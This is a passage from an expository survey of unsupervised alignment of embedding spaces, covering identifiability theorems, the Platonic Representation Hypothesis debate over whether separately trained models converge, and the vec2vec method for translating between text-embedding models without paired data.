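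Syrota and colleagues also prove that the absence of symmetry is generic, meaning that an arbitrarily small change to the density can remove every symmetry, and sufficiently small changes to an asymmetric density can't create one. For example, data spread evenly over a sphere is unchanged by every rotation. If slightly more data is concentrated at one point, the only remaining symmetries are rotations about the axis through that point and reflections that keep the point fixed. Adding a second, smaller concentration away from that axis leaves a single reflection, and a third can remove that too.

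A symmetry that the data barely break is still a practical problem. Flipping every picture in a collection of faces from left to right leaves the collection looking almost the same. In experiments on such a collection, the group's method succeeded in 28 of 35 runs. In the other seven, it matched between 87% and 99% of faces to their mirror images and at most 11% to themselves. Similarly, the test loss rose only slightly for the flipped brain scans.

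Some training methods make symmetry more likely. Contrastive training, a common way to produce text embeddings, brings related items together and pushes all others apart, which tends to spread the embeddings evenly over a sphere. Another method, LeJEPA, pushes them towards a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction. If training fully achieved either distribution, every rotation would leave it unchanged, and matching distances and distributions could not determine which rotation aligns two models. Real training presumably stops short of this, so an alignment method has to rely on whatever unevenness remains.

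In image experiments with two models that assume different distributions for their embeddings, pullback distances correlated above 0.97 between the models, while ordinary distances correlated at 0.71 on handwritten digits and 0.61 on pictures of clothing. On the digits, the method found the correct counterpart for 95.5% of test images, compared with 57.1% for the best other method that used no pairs or labels. In a harder test with two models trained on different lung cells, it found the correct counterpart for up to 38% of 10,000 new cells and the right type of cell for about 90%. Computing pullback distances requires decoders, which turn embeddings back into data, and a way to measure distances between the data themselves.

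### What one known correspondence adds

In the rectangle, knowing that A corresponds to A rules out all three wrong matchings, since each of them moves A, but knowing the match for a concept at the centre would rule out none. One known pair is also not enough for a sphere, because everything can still rotate about the known point. In general, identifying a distance-preserving map takes one more pair than the surface has dimensions, and the pairs must be suitably placed.

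Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*, show that one pair is enough under a different assumption. They do not assume that the map preserves distances. Their theorem, published in May 2026, has these conditions:

- The target data come from the source data through a smooth, invertible map g, with no randomness.
- Each source coordinate affects only some of the target coordinates. More precisely, for every source coordinate there is a group of target coordinates that have only that source coordinate as a common influence.
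- The derivatives of g vary enough across the data to exclude degenerate cases.
- One exact pair (x, g(x)) is known, with x drawn at random from the source data.

One then considers all invertible maps that match the distributions and the known pair, and chooses the one with the fewest non-zero derivatives on average over the data. With probability one, this map is g.

The proof first uses the sparse influences to reduce the possible errors to reordering the source coordinates and changing the scale of each one separately. Matching the distributions then leaves only finitely many of these errors. For example, a coordinate with a symmetrical distribution might be reversed, or two coordinates with the same distribution might be exchanged. A reversal leaves only one value unchanged, and an exchange only a negligible fraction of points, so a random pair almost certainly reveals either error.

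In a two-dimensional test, adding one pair reduced the translation error from 0.83 to 0.17. The method also learned to rotate handwritten digits by 90 degrees without changing one digit into another. The researchers used ten pairs for turning line drawings into rotated photographs of shoes, because real images satisfy the conditions only approximately and training does not find the exact optimum.

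The sparsity condition is plausible for images, where a pixel often affects only a small area of the output, but much less plausible for embeddings. An arbitrary rotation makes every new coordinate depend on every old one, which violates the condition even though a rotation is a simple relation between two embedding spaces. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that one dictionary entry could align two language models.

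Knowing which groups correspond can also fix the matching, even if we don't know any individual pairs. *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* (2025) builds on a proof that two pairs of corresponding groups can be enough. To fit the data, a wrong map would then have to preserve the distribution within each group as well as overall. The choice of groups matters too. If we know only that A and B form one group in the rectangle and C and D another, we still can't tell left from right.

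### Whale communication and common ground

All these results assume that the two sides describe the same things equally often. Whales and people don't. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, drop this assumption, since translations of whale communication would not resemble ordinary English text. (Whales do not discuss smartphones.) They replace the sample of target text with a prior, which is a probability ρ(y) that expresses how plausible the text y would be as a translation. A language model could supply it, perhaps after a prompt that describes whales and their surroundings. Given source texts x₁, …, x_m, the method chooses the translator f that maximises

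ρ(f(x₁)) × ρ(f(x₂)) × … × ρ(f(x_m)).

The prior has to contain knowledge about the world as well as grammar. The language model GPT-3, for example, gave a calf nursing from its mother over 1,000 times the probability of a calf nursing from its father. Coherence between sentences also helps. GPT-3 gave similar probabilities to openings in which someone returns from a reef and from an ocean basin, but when the text went on to mention many sea turtles at the reef, the consistent version became about 10,000 times more likely than the inconsistent one. A translator that confuses the two places might produce a plausible sentence, but its errors should accumulate over many texts.

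To find out how much text this takes, Goldwasser and colleagues analyse two simplified models of language. In the first, every sentence states a relation between two concepts, such as one animal eating another. Their example has three Welsh sentences, "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog". The English sentences say that sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, sharks eat sharks, and herring eat mysidacea (small crustaceans). "Bwytaodd" is in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". Only "siarc" occurs twice in one sentence, so it must mean "shark". "Eog" is then salmon, and "bennog" is herring. Without the first Welsh sentence, "siarc", "eog" and "bennog" could equally well mean salmon, herring and mysidacea, because salmon eat herring and herring eat mysidacea.

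The general version has n target concepts, of which an unknown r also occur in the source language, and random relations between them. The agreement α is the common ground. With probability α, a relation is present in both languages or absent from both, and otherwise its presence in each is independent. If each source concept has an average of d relations leading from it to other source concepts, then with 99% probability the share of mistranslated sentences is at most of the order of

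log n / (α²d) + (1/α) √(r log n / m).

More text reduces only the second term. The first term comes from ambiguities in the relations themselves, and shrinks only with more relations per concept or more common ground. Halving the common ground α quadruples the first term, and offsetting that would take four times as many relations per concept. A richer language is therefore easier to translate, because it has more relations that a wrong matching could contradict.

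This formula omits large constants. Suppose both languages have the same 10,000 concepts, each with relations to about 1,000 others, and α is 0.5. The first term of the full bound is then 2.9, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 1. With ten times as many concepts and ten times as many relations per concept, the bound guarantees an error of at most 36%, given enough text. Actual errors may be much lower. The theorem is better evidence about what helps than about how much text a project would need.

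The second model assumes no relations and no grammar. Its common ground is "common nonsense", texts that neither language would contain, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow". A random fraction α of all possible texts is nonsense in this sense. A translator with error rate ε turns a source text into nonsense with a probability of about αε, so it survives m texts with a probability of about e^(−αεm). If there are |Θ| possible translators, m texts will probably eliminate all those with error rates well above

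ln |Θ| / (αm).

The full bound also requires the source language to contain enough different texts. For a translator that takes 1,000 bits to specify, with α = 0.1, about 4.2 million source texts and a language of at least 67 million possible texts are enough for the bound to guarantee an error rate of 1%. The requirement grows in proportion to the number of bits. Goldwasser's group proves that for some sets of translators, no method could do better by more than a constant factor.

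In both models, the translator has to be much simpler than the language. The first allows only translators that replace concepts one by one, and the second counts the bits needed to specify the translator. Without such a limit, a program could assign a plausible English sentence to every whale call. The group points out that a conversation through a wrong translator might even seem natural to both speakers.

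### Uniqueness, data and computation

A unique correct matching may still be impossible to find in practice, because there is too little data or the search is too hard. In the earlier experiment with English vectors from different algorithms, for example, a good map existed but the search failed to find it.

How much data one needs depends partly on whether both sides contain the same items. Syrota and colleagues prove that if two models have encoded the same random sample of at least three data points in an unknown order, the distances almost always determine the order, even if the points are drawn uniformly from a sphere. This works because three random points almost always form a triangle with unequal sides, so the sample lacks the sphere's symmetry. If the models have encoded different samples, the irregularities of one don't help match it to the other, and only the underlying distribution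 can be used. For this case, Syrota and colleagues prove that the best-scoring matching approaches the correct one as the samples grow, provided the distribution has no symmetry, but they do not prove how fast. The vocabularies of two languages fall between these two cases, since most common words have at least an approximate counterpart.

Finding the best solution is a separate problem, and neither group proves that it can be done efficiently. Goldwasser and colleagues tested their first model of language with nine source concepts and ten target concepts, which allow 3.6 million possible translators. With 100 concepts on each side, there would be about 10¹⁵⁸. Syrota's group uses Gromov-Wasserstein matching, which can get stuck in a poor solution. For data with no symmetry on a sphere, this method alone ended more than 90 degrees from the correct rotation in at least four of ten runs, for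 every sample size up to 256 points. With eight or more points, the group avoided these failures by first comparing each point's distribution of distances to all the others, much as VecMap compares sorted similarity profiles. This first step is a convex problem, so the search can't get stuck in a poor solution there.

### When the two sides describe different things

If the two models don't cover the same subject matter, the best-fitting matching can be unique and still wrong. In the rectangle example with the fifth concept E at (1, 1), suppose the second model has no counterpart of E but has an unrelated concept F at (3, 1). Then matching E with F, A with B, B with A, C with D and D with C is the only matching of the five concepts that preserves every distance exactly, and all five pairs are wrong. Without E and F, the correct matching would at least be one of the four that preserve every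 distance. Whatever breaks the symmetry must therefore be something both models share, and we can't tell from distances alone whether it is.

Most of the theorems exclude this situation by assumption. CycleGAN and the single-alignment theorem require an invertible map between all of one side and all of the other, so every source item needs exactly one counterpart. They also require corresponding items to be equally common, which fails if temperature comes up in half the documents in one collection and hardly any in the other. Syrota's theorem requires both models to describe the same surface with the same density. For a model trained on molecules and one trained on novels, there is no agreed way to measure distances between the data, so the pullback distances have no common basis.

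*Identifiable Shared Component Analysis of Unpaired Multimodal Mixtures* (Timilsina, Shrestha and Fu, 2024) allows for some differences between the two sides. It assumes the data on each side are a linear mixture of shared components, such as the meaning of a word, and private ones, such as the peculiarities of its language. The method looks for a linear map from each side so that the two outputs have the same distribution. The private components must make the two sides differ enough to guarantee that the outputs contain only shared components. If all the components are normally distributed, for instance, outputs that mix shared and private components can match just as well.

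Further conditions are needed to ensure that the shared components also line up with one another. In one version of the theorem, the components must be independent and not normally distributed, and none may have a symmetric distribution or one that is a rescaled copy of another's. The method often struggled with real data, and the researchers suspect that the data did not meet these conditions. With as many known pairs as shared components, the only conditions on the shared components' distribution are that it is continuous and the same on both sides.

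The whale theory allows the most mismatch between the two languages, since the source language can cover only a small part of what people talk about, and its topics can come up with different frequencies. It still requires every source text to have a correct translation that the prior does not rule out. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a mermaid fluent in both English and whale communication who reaches a passage about the whales' sonar sense. Lacking suitable words, she might have to translate it as "something about echolocation".

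## Do independently trained models converge on the same representation?

Matching by structure works only if the two sides already have similar structures. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) argues that neural networks increasingly meet this condition because they are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when their training objectives, data and modalities (kinds of data, such as text and images) differ. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of objects. Texts and images correspond to the shadows, and according to the hypothesis, larger models with more varied training should recover more of the reality behind them.

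The AI safety researcher John Wentworth had proposed a similar idea, the natural abstraction hypothesis, in 2021. He conjectured that most things affect distant parts of the world only through a small amount of summary information. For example, to predict where a football will land, one needs its position, speed and spin, but not the position of every molecule in it. Wentworth thinks such summaries are roughly what human concepts stand for, and that many different kinds of learner would arrive at the same ones. His hypothesis is about which concepts a learner forms, whereas the Platonic hypothesis is about similarities between embeddings, which are easier to measure.

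### An argument for convergence

Huh and his co-authors derive convergence for an idealised world of separate events that occur one after another with fixed probabilities. Models learn from observations of these events, such as pictures or sentences. The same event always gives the same observation, and different events give different ones, so no information is lost.

A contrastive model learns to tell positive pairs, which are two observations from nearby times, from negative pairs, which are two observations drawn independently. It does so through the dot product of their embeddings, much as skip-gram learns which words are neighbours. With enough data and perfect training, the dot product of the embeddings of a and b becomes

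f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a | b) / P(a)] + c,

where P(a) is how often a occurs overall, P(a | b) is how often it occurs near b, and c is a constant. The logarithm is known as pointwise mutual information. If a makes up 2% of all observations but 10% of those near b, it is log 5, or about 1.61. (A further condition on the probabilities ensures that embeddings with these dot products exist.)

Each event has exactly one picture and one sentence, so the percentages are the same for pictures as for sentences. A model trained only on the pictures and a model trained only on the sentences therefore learn the same dot products, up to the constant. The constant cancels when computing distances, so the two models agree on every distance. An orthogonal map plus a shift then takes one set of embeddings to the other, which is exactly the condition that methods like Wasserstein Procrustes need.

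Real observations lose information. A caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows, and no photograph conveys the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example Huh's group credits to a reviewer. The group suggests that in such cases two models will align only up to a limit set by the information their data share and by each model's capacity.

They also give three reasons to expect real models to move towards the ideal. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for one, larger models are better at finding the best representation if there is one, and neural networks tend to prefer simple solutions. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) supports the point about tasks with a theoretical result. It implies that convergence can occur if a model's tasks together cover all the variables underlying the data, which is hard to achieve for a model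 with a narrow purpose.

### The original evidence

Huh's group mostly measured similarity by neighbour overlap. If N_A(i) is the set of the k nearest neighbours of item i in model A, and N_B(i) is the same for model B, then for n items

overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k.

Comparing an image model with a language model requires paired data, in which item i is an image for the image model and its caption for the language model.

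Among 78 image models, those that did well on more benchmark tasks also had more similar neighbourhoods. Huh and his co-authors then compared image models with language models on 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia, using each item's ten nearest neighbours. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbourhoods overlapped with those of the image models. The scores reached only 0.16, meaning that the models shared about 1.6 of each item's ten neighbours, compared with 0.1 neighbours expected by chance. They leave open whether this is strong alignment plus noise or poor alignment. More detailed captions raised the score, as one would expect if information missing from the captions was part of the problem.

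The main alternative is centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each model, one subtracts the average embedding and makes a table of the dot products between all pairs of items. If the tables are K and L,

CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² × Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²).

CKA is the cosine between the two tables, each treated as one long vector. In the earlier example of a cat, a dog and a truck, the quarter turn leaves both measures at 1. Doubling the first coordinate lowers CKA to 0.987, but every item keeps its nearest neighbour.

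CKA takes every pair of items into account, however unrelated. Huh's group doubted that the exact similarity between an orange and Bill Gates matters much. They tried CKA first and found only a "very weak trend", even between models of the same modality. So the theory predicted that models would agree on all distances, but the main evidence concerned only which items are close together.

Like representational similarity analysis, both measures need known pairs, so a high score doesn't show that anyone could find the matching without them. Huh and his co-authors suggest that convergence may explain why unpaired translation works. Vec2vec, a method for translating between the embeddings of text models, later built on that idea.

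### Subtracting chance agreement

Some of the agreement that these measures detect would appear between unrelated models too. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways in which larger models can score higher without being more alike.

The first is width, the number of dimensions d of the embeddings. In a space with very many dimensions, unrelated vectors are nearly at right angles, so each model's table of dot products is close to zero except on the diagonal, where each item is compared with itself. Two such tables look alike whatever the items are. The chance level of CKA grows roughly as d/n, where n is the number of test items. In the comparisons that Gröger's group repeated, d/n ranged from 0.19 to 8, so there were often more dimensions than test items. The chance level of neighbour overlap doesn't depend on width. It is k/(n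 − 1) for k neighbours, or 0.0098 for 10 neighbours and 1,024 items.

Nobody knows in advance which layers of two networks correspond, so researchers usually compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper networks therefore tend to get higher scores by chance. Two models with 24 and 32 layers give 768 comparisons, and the highest of 768 scores will tend to exceed the highest of 100 even if all of them are noise.

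To correct for both effects, Gröger and his co-authors shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their images, and repeat the whole analysis, including the choice of the best layers. After many shuffles, they take as a threshold τ the score that only about 5% of the shuffled results exceed. A raw score s then becomes

(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or 0 if this is negative. A raw score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.20 gives a calibrated score of 0.375, and a perfect score of 1 stays at 1.

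They applied this to 204 pairs of an image model and a language model, on the same kind of Wikipedia data that Huh's group had used. After calibration, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For a distance based on the Procrustes step, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA restricted to short distances showed no alignment after calibration, so the models seemed to match in which items are neighbours but not in how far apart they are. Comparisons between video and language models gave similar results.

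Gröger's group therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, under which models converge only on shared local neighbourhoods. This is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, because agreement on all distances implies agreement on neighbours, but not the reverse. The difference matters for matching without pairs, because orthogonal maps and Gromov-Wasserstein matching both rely on distances and have much less information to use if two models share only their neighbourhoods.

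### Larger test sets

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Back into Plato's Cave* that two models can agree on an item's ten nearest neighbours among a thousand simply because such a small collection contains nothing closer. If it has only a few cars, both models will pick them as a car's neighbours. Among millions of images, the image model may pick cars in the same pose while the language model picks captions that name the same make, so their neighbours no longer overlap even though both choices are reasonable.

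Koepke's group measured how much the nearest neighbours of an item overlap between the image model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA. As the collection grew from 1,024 items to 15 million, the overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008 for ten neighbours and from 0.058 to 0.001 for a single neighbour. Two image models, or two language models, still had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections. The image–text overlap stayed stable only if the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the collection. For 15 million items that is 150,000 neighbours, so the remaining alignment is coarse.

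The researchers used a language model to write descriptions of up to 500 words for images from ImageNet, a collection sorted into classes such as breeds of dog. Longer descriptions improved agreement between image and language models only up to 100 to 250 words. By that length, CKA had reached 83–92% of the level found between different image models, but the rank correlation between all the distances in the two models, a form of representational similarity analysis, had reached only 51–58%. According to their analysis, CKA mostly reflects a few broad directions in which the embeddings vary, and image and text models agree best on those. Averaging all the images of a class raised agreement to 0.79, compared with 0.94 for the least similar pair of image models.

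Koepke and colleagues also checked whether alignment kept rising as language models improved after 2024. It did not when they measured improvement by four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge. A line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' alignment worse than guessing the newer models' average would have. The trend partly continued when they ranked models by how well they predict ordinary text. However, they held the image model fixed, which may itself limit the alignment. They saw the same levelling off with all four sizes of DINOv2, but did not test newer image models with the newer language models.

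The fall in overlap is partly due to how overlap is measured. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, a reply to several of these studies, Shi, Han and colleagues (October 2026) prove that the overlap depends on how many items are inside a neighbourhood's boundary in one model but outside it in the other. With k fixed, a larger collection brings that boundary closer to each item, so the test compares the models at a finer scale.

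But how far the overlap falls still depends on which models are compared. When Shi's group increased a collection of captioned photographs from 256 to 16,384, the median overlap between image and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. Their fitted slopes imply that the same increase would reduce the overlap between two image models by a little over half, and would hardly change it for two language models that differ only in their random seed. Fine-grained agreement is therefore possible, and it is much stronger between models of the same modality. Both groups find that the overlap between images and text is stable when the neighbourhood is a fixed percentage of the collection and shrinks when it is a fixed number of items. They disagree about whether that counts against convergence.

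### Neighbours, trees and distances

Gröger's comparison changed two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores the size of distances, while CKA is global and depends on it. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, tried to separate the two with a global measure that ignores the size of distances. They link all the items into a minimum spanning tree, the network that connects everything with the smallest total length, and count the links that two models have in common. For n items there are n − 1 links, so

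tree overlap = (number of shared links) / (n − 1).

In the earlier example with the words A, B, C and D, the tree consists of the links AB, AC and AD.

They then made both measures stricter about distances. Each shared link or neighbour counts only with the weight

exp(−|log D_A − log D_B| / τ),

where D_A and D_B are its lengths in the two models after rescaling, and τ (a different quantity from the calibration threshold) controls the tolerance. For lengths of 0.5 and 0.6, the weight is 0.83 if τ is 1, and practically zero if τ is 0.01. After calibration, tree overlap and neighbour overlap both generally rose with the capacity of the models. As the demands on distances became stricter, both trends flattened. You's group concluded that models converge on which items are related, globally as well as locally, and much less on how far apart they are.

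Tree overlap is weaker evidence for the global part than it looks, because it largely repeats neighbour overlap with k = 1. Shi and colleagues prove that the tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. These links make up the whole tree in the four-word example, and they made up about 88% of the shared links for image and language models. The remaining shared links were more common than expected by chance in nearly all pairs of models, but did not clearly become more common as models grew.

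In their Lattice Representation Hypothesis, Shi's group argue that the whole dispute arises because researchers apply tests of different strength to the same models. The strictest test is whether two models agree on all distances between items. A weaker test is whether they put all those distances in the same order, and a weaker one again is whether, for each item, they rank the other items by distance in the same order. Agreement on the k nearest neighbours is weaker still. Spanning trees also follow from the order of all distances, but they belong to a separate branch because neighbours and trees don't determine each other. Huh's group predict from theory that models will pass the strictest test, but their evidence comes from one of the weakest.

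Models can pass a weaker test and fail a stronger one even under ideal conditions. In the idealised world above, Shi and colleagues prove that two different contrastive objectives lead to different distances. If D is the squared distance between two items under one objective, the squared distance under the other is

2(1 − e^(−D/(2t))),

where t is a setting called the temperature. With t = 0.5, squared distances of 1 and 2 become 1.26 and 1.73. The order stays the same, so both models have the same neighbours and the same tree, but no rotation takes one to the other. The Platonic argument therefore needs the same kind of objective on both sides, as well as observations that lose nothing.

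The training procedure can matter as much as the objective. Shi's group also studied a linear autoencoder, a simple network that compresses data and reconstructs it. Like the word vectors that Carrington and colleagues studied, its embeddings can stretch without changing the output. Without a penalty on large weights, none of 500 pairs of training runs reached a CKA of 0.99, even with unlimited data. With the penalty and at least 4,096 training examples, pairs reliably reached that level.

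Pretrained image and language models differ in the order of their distances, so no increasing function can map one model's distances exactly onto the other's. When Shi and colleagues allowed any increasing function, it explained at most about 0.1% more of the typical discrepancy than a straight line did.

### Can calibration remove a real trend?

The most direct reply to Gröger's group concerns calibration. Suppose a small model has a raw score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.20, and a larger one has a raw score of 0.55 and a threshold of 0.40. The raw score rises with size, but the calibrated score falls from 0.375 to 0.25. If chance accounts for more of the larger model's score, the correction is right. But Gröger's group calibrated the highest score over all pairs of layers. The layers with the highest chance level then tend to determine the threshold, and they may not be the layers with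 the highest real score.

The chance level itself can be calculated. With randomly shuffled pairs, the average CKA is exactly

√(r_A × r_B) / (n − 1),

where r_A and r_B are the effective dimensions of the two sets of embeddings, a measure of how many directions they really use. If both are 200 and there are 1,024 items, the chance level is about 0.20.

Shi's group measured CKA across four families of language models. The table gives the average rank correlation between CKA and model size, where 1 means that CKA always increased with size.

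| Family | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

For LLaMA-1, calibration turned a rising trend into a falling one. The threshold rose at least as fast as the raw score in the three families that lost the trend, but more slowly in Pythia, which kept it. When the researchers compared layers chosen in advance, in the middle or at the end of the network, the calibrated trend kept its direction in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

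This is a good reason to distrust the lost trend, but it is weak evidence for global convergence. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have three sizes each, and three models can be ordered in only six ways, so even a perfect trend would occur by chance one time in six. The explanation is also incomplete. Shi's group expected the LLaMA-1 trend to keep its direction when they calibrated each pair of layers separately before taking the maximum, but it fell to −0.88.

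The trend in neighbour overlap that remains after calibration can depend on whether researchers clip extreme values in the embeddings before comparing them. Huh's group did, and later studies mostly did the same. With clipping, the trends for BLOOMZ at the middle layers were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap. Without it, they were −1.00 and −0.92.

### Shared attributes

Why would models agree on neighbours and not on distances? Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, propose that an embedding is a weighted sum of directions that stand for attributes. Their formula for the embedding of an item X is

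f(X) = A(Z(X) ⊙ M(X)) + noise.

Z(X) is a list of ones and zeros that records which attributes X has, and it is the same for every model. M(X) lists the weight a particular model gives each attribute, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Each column of A is the model's direction for one attribute.

If those directions are nearly at right angles, the similarity between two items comes almost entirely from the attributes they share. A cat shares "animal", "furry" and "pet" with a dog, and perhaps nothing with a truck. Any model that gives these attributes reasonable weights will put the cat nearer to the dog than to the truck, but the exact distances depend on the weights.

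To test this, Bangachev's group used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each embedding as a combination of a few directions from a long list. The rewritten versions were often more similar across models than the original embeddings. Representations of common English words were also more similar across models than those of rare words. The disagreement was roughly proportional to the inverse square root of a word's frequency, which is also how the error in an estimated average shrinks as the number of examples grows.

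The account fits the pattern of the evidence well, but it assumes that all models use the same attributes, which is most of what the Platonic hypothesis was meant to explain. "Pet" is an attribute that matters to people, and a model could learn it from how people write even if it isn't a natural division of the world.

### The world, human data or architecture?

Models can have similar representations even without training. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 language models from different families on 800 reasoning problems, then repeated the comparison with untrained versions that had random weights. The untrained models were more alike than the trained ones, with a higher average CKA (0.864 compared with 0.612) and a higher neighbour overlap (0.592 compared with 0.435).

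Chance can't explain the neighbour overlap, since with five neighbours and 800 problems it would produce an overlap below 0.01. A more likely explanation is that all the models read the same problems, and even a random network tends to give similar texts similar embeddings. Usama and Chang attribute the agreement to the models' shared transformer architecture. Shuffling the pairs doesn't control for the shared input, because it also destroys any agreement that comes from that input. Studies of convergence should therefore include both a shuffled baseline and a separate comparison with untrained networks.

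The exact figures need replication. Elsewhere in the paper, the average CKA for trained models is between 0.83 and 0.90 on problems of varying difficulty, and the main text does not explain why it is only 0.612 here. The result also applies mainly to models that receive the same input. An image and its caption have almost nothing in common as raw data, so two untrained networks would presumably not represent them similarly. The overlap between image and language models must therefore come largely from training.

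Usama and Chang also found that models' representations were more similar in earlier layers than in later ones. CKA averaged 0.875 in the earlier layers, before a probe could predict whether the model would answer correctly, and 0.274 in the later ones. Models may therefore represent the content of a problem much more similarly than they represent how to answer it.

Architecture may also matter for models that predict how a physical scene will change. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained several such predictors on the same simulated tasks, such as pushing an object or moving a rope, each with a different image model to process its visual input. Those with transformer-based image models generally became more similar during training. One that used a ResNet, an older design based on convolutions, did not. The researchers see this as a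 sign that architecture constrains convergence. But the ResNet version also performed worst on most of the tasks, including one where it succeeded in 26% of trials while the others succeeded in at least 68%. Supporters of the Platonic hypothesis would expect a weak model to be less similar to the others.

Shared data are harder to rule out. Nearly all the models in these comparisons learned from material made by people, who choose what to photograph and describe it in the same categories they use in other texts. Some of the image models learned directly from human labels, and CLIP, which has some of the highest scores in Huh's comparison, learned from captions. Koepke and colleagues say that one would expect overlapping internet data to produce broad agreement on categories. Usama and Chang cite a 2025 study that identified overlap in data and tasks as a cause of similarity between models.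 Huh and colleagues add that researchers often try to make AI systems resemble people, and that everyone builds on the same few kinds of hardware and network.

The best evidence that the world itself contributes to convergence is a small experiment on colour by Huh's group. They arranged colours by similarity, based on which ones tend to occur near each other in the pixels of photographs. The arrangement roughly matched those they obtained from language models trained only on text, as well as the way people perceive colours. Nobody set the pixel values to fit how people talk about colour, but people did take the photographs, and colour is an unusually simple domain with only a few dimensions.

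A stronger test would compare models trained on data that people neither described nor selected for human interest. Models of molecules and materials come closer to this, although scientists choose their data too. Huh and colleagues limit their argument to systems that perform well on many tasks, and accept that a program that predicts protein structures may share little with one that keeps a car in its lane. Their argument might or might not cover a model trained only on technical data, depending on how broad its training is. If today's models agree mainly because they learn from human data, such a model would agree with them much less. If they agree mainly because they learn about the same world, it should still share some structure with human concepts, but only where their subject matter overlaps, and perhaps only at the level of broad categories.

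## Can the embeddings of one text model be translated into another's without pairs?

The studies of convergence compared models using known pairs. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to translate between text-embedding models, which represent a whole sentence or passage as a single vector, without such pairs. They imagine someone who has obtained a database of embeddings, but not the texts or the model that produced them. This person knows only that the texts are in English, and can run a different embedding model on any text. The goal is to turn each unknown vector into the one that the second model would produce for the same text. Success would matter for privacy, because translated embeddings reveal information about the source texts.

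Unlike a common word, a passage in the database may have no counterpart in the other sample, so the program has to learn the alignment map from two samples of different texts.

Jha and colleagues conjecture that networks with the same training objective and modality, but different data and architectures, converge so closely that one can learn to translate between their embeddings without pairs. They call this the strong Platonic representation hypothesis. It goes further than the hypothesis of Huh's group by adding that the shared structure can be discovered, but it covers fewer models, since Huh's group also expected convergence across objectives and modalities.

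### How vec2vec works

Their method, vec2vec, passes every embedding through a shared latent space, an intermediate set of coordinates meant to suit both models. Input adapters A₁ and A₂, which are small neural networks, convert the embeddings of models 1 and 2 into latent vectors. A network T, common to both models, processes these vectors, and output adapters B₁ and B₂ convert the result into the coordinates of either model. The translation from model 1 to model 2 is

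F₁ = B₂ ∘ T ∘ A₁ (first A₁, then T, then B₂),

while R₁ = B₁ ∘ T ∘ A₁ takes an embedding into the latent space and back to where it came from. F₂ and R₂ do the same for model 2. Training combines four losses:

- The adversarial loss works as in the method of Conneau's group, except that there are discriminators for the two models' latent vectors as well as for the translated embeddings.
- The reconstruction loss, ‖R₁(x) − x‖², penalises any information that an embedding loses on its way through the latent space.
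- The cycle-consistency loss, ‖F₂(F₁(x)) − x‖², is the same round-trip requirement as in CycleGAN.
- The similarity loss is meant to keep the dot product of any two embeddings the same after translation. (The printed formula compares pairs of texts in one batch with unrelated pairs in the other. That would penalise even a perfect translator, so it is presumably a slip.)

None of these losses needs paired data. Reconstruction and cycle consistency do little to identify the correct map, because a wrong map can also return each embedding to its starting point, as Moriakov and colleagues proved. The similarity loss rules out maps that distort distances, much as restricting the search to orthogonal maps does. The remaining candidates are roughly rotations, and the adversarial loss can be used to distinguish between them only if the clouds of embeddings are uneven enough.

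### Results on Wikipedia text

Jha and colleagues mainly tested five models with 109 to 278 million parameters, which all produce vectors of 768 numbers. GTE, E5 and Stella are all adapted from an older language model, BERT, while GTR is based on T5 and Granite on RoBERTa. The texts came from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries with answers from Wikipedia. For each pair of models, one encoded a million passages and the other a different million. Both models then encoded the same new passages in groups of 8,192. A translation counted as correct if the nearest of the 8,192 target embeddings belonged to the same passage.

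This top-1 accuracy was between 0.82 and 1.00 for all 20 directions of translation. The scores between the three models based on BERT are weak evidence for vec2vec, because those models' vectors already scored at least 0.99 without translation. The three models had evidently kept similar coordinates. The 14 directions between models with different origins are the real test, because untranslated vectors scored 0.00 there. In those directions, vec2vec scored between 0.82 (from E5 to GTR) and 1.00 (from Stella to GTR).

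Gromov-Wasserstein matching also scored 0.00 in those 14 directions, even though its task was easier because both sides had embeddings of the same texts. Good maps existed, so this looks like another failure of the search. Vec2vec also worked between GTE and a much larger model, Qwen, which has 4 billion parameters and produces 2,560 numbers per text. Among 1,024 candidates, its accuracy was 0.92 from GTE to Qwen and 0.88 from Qwen to GTE.

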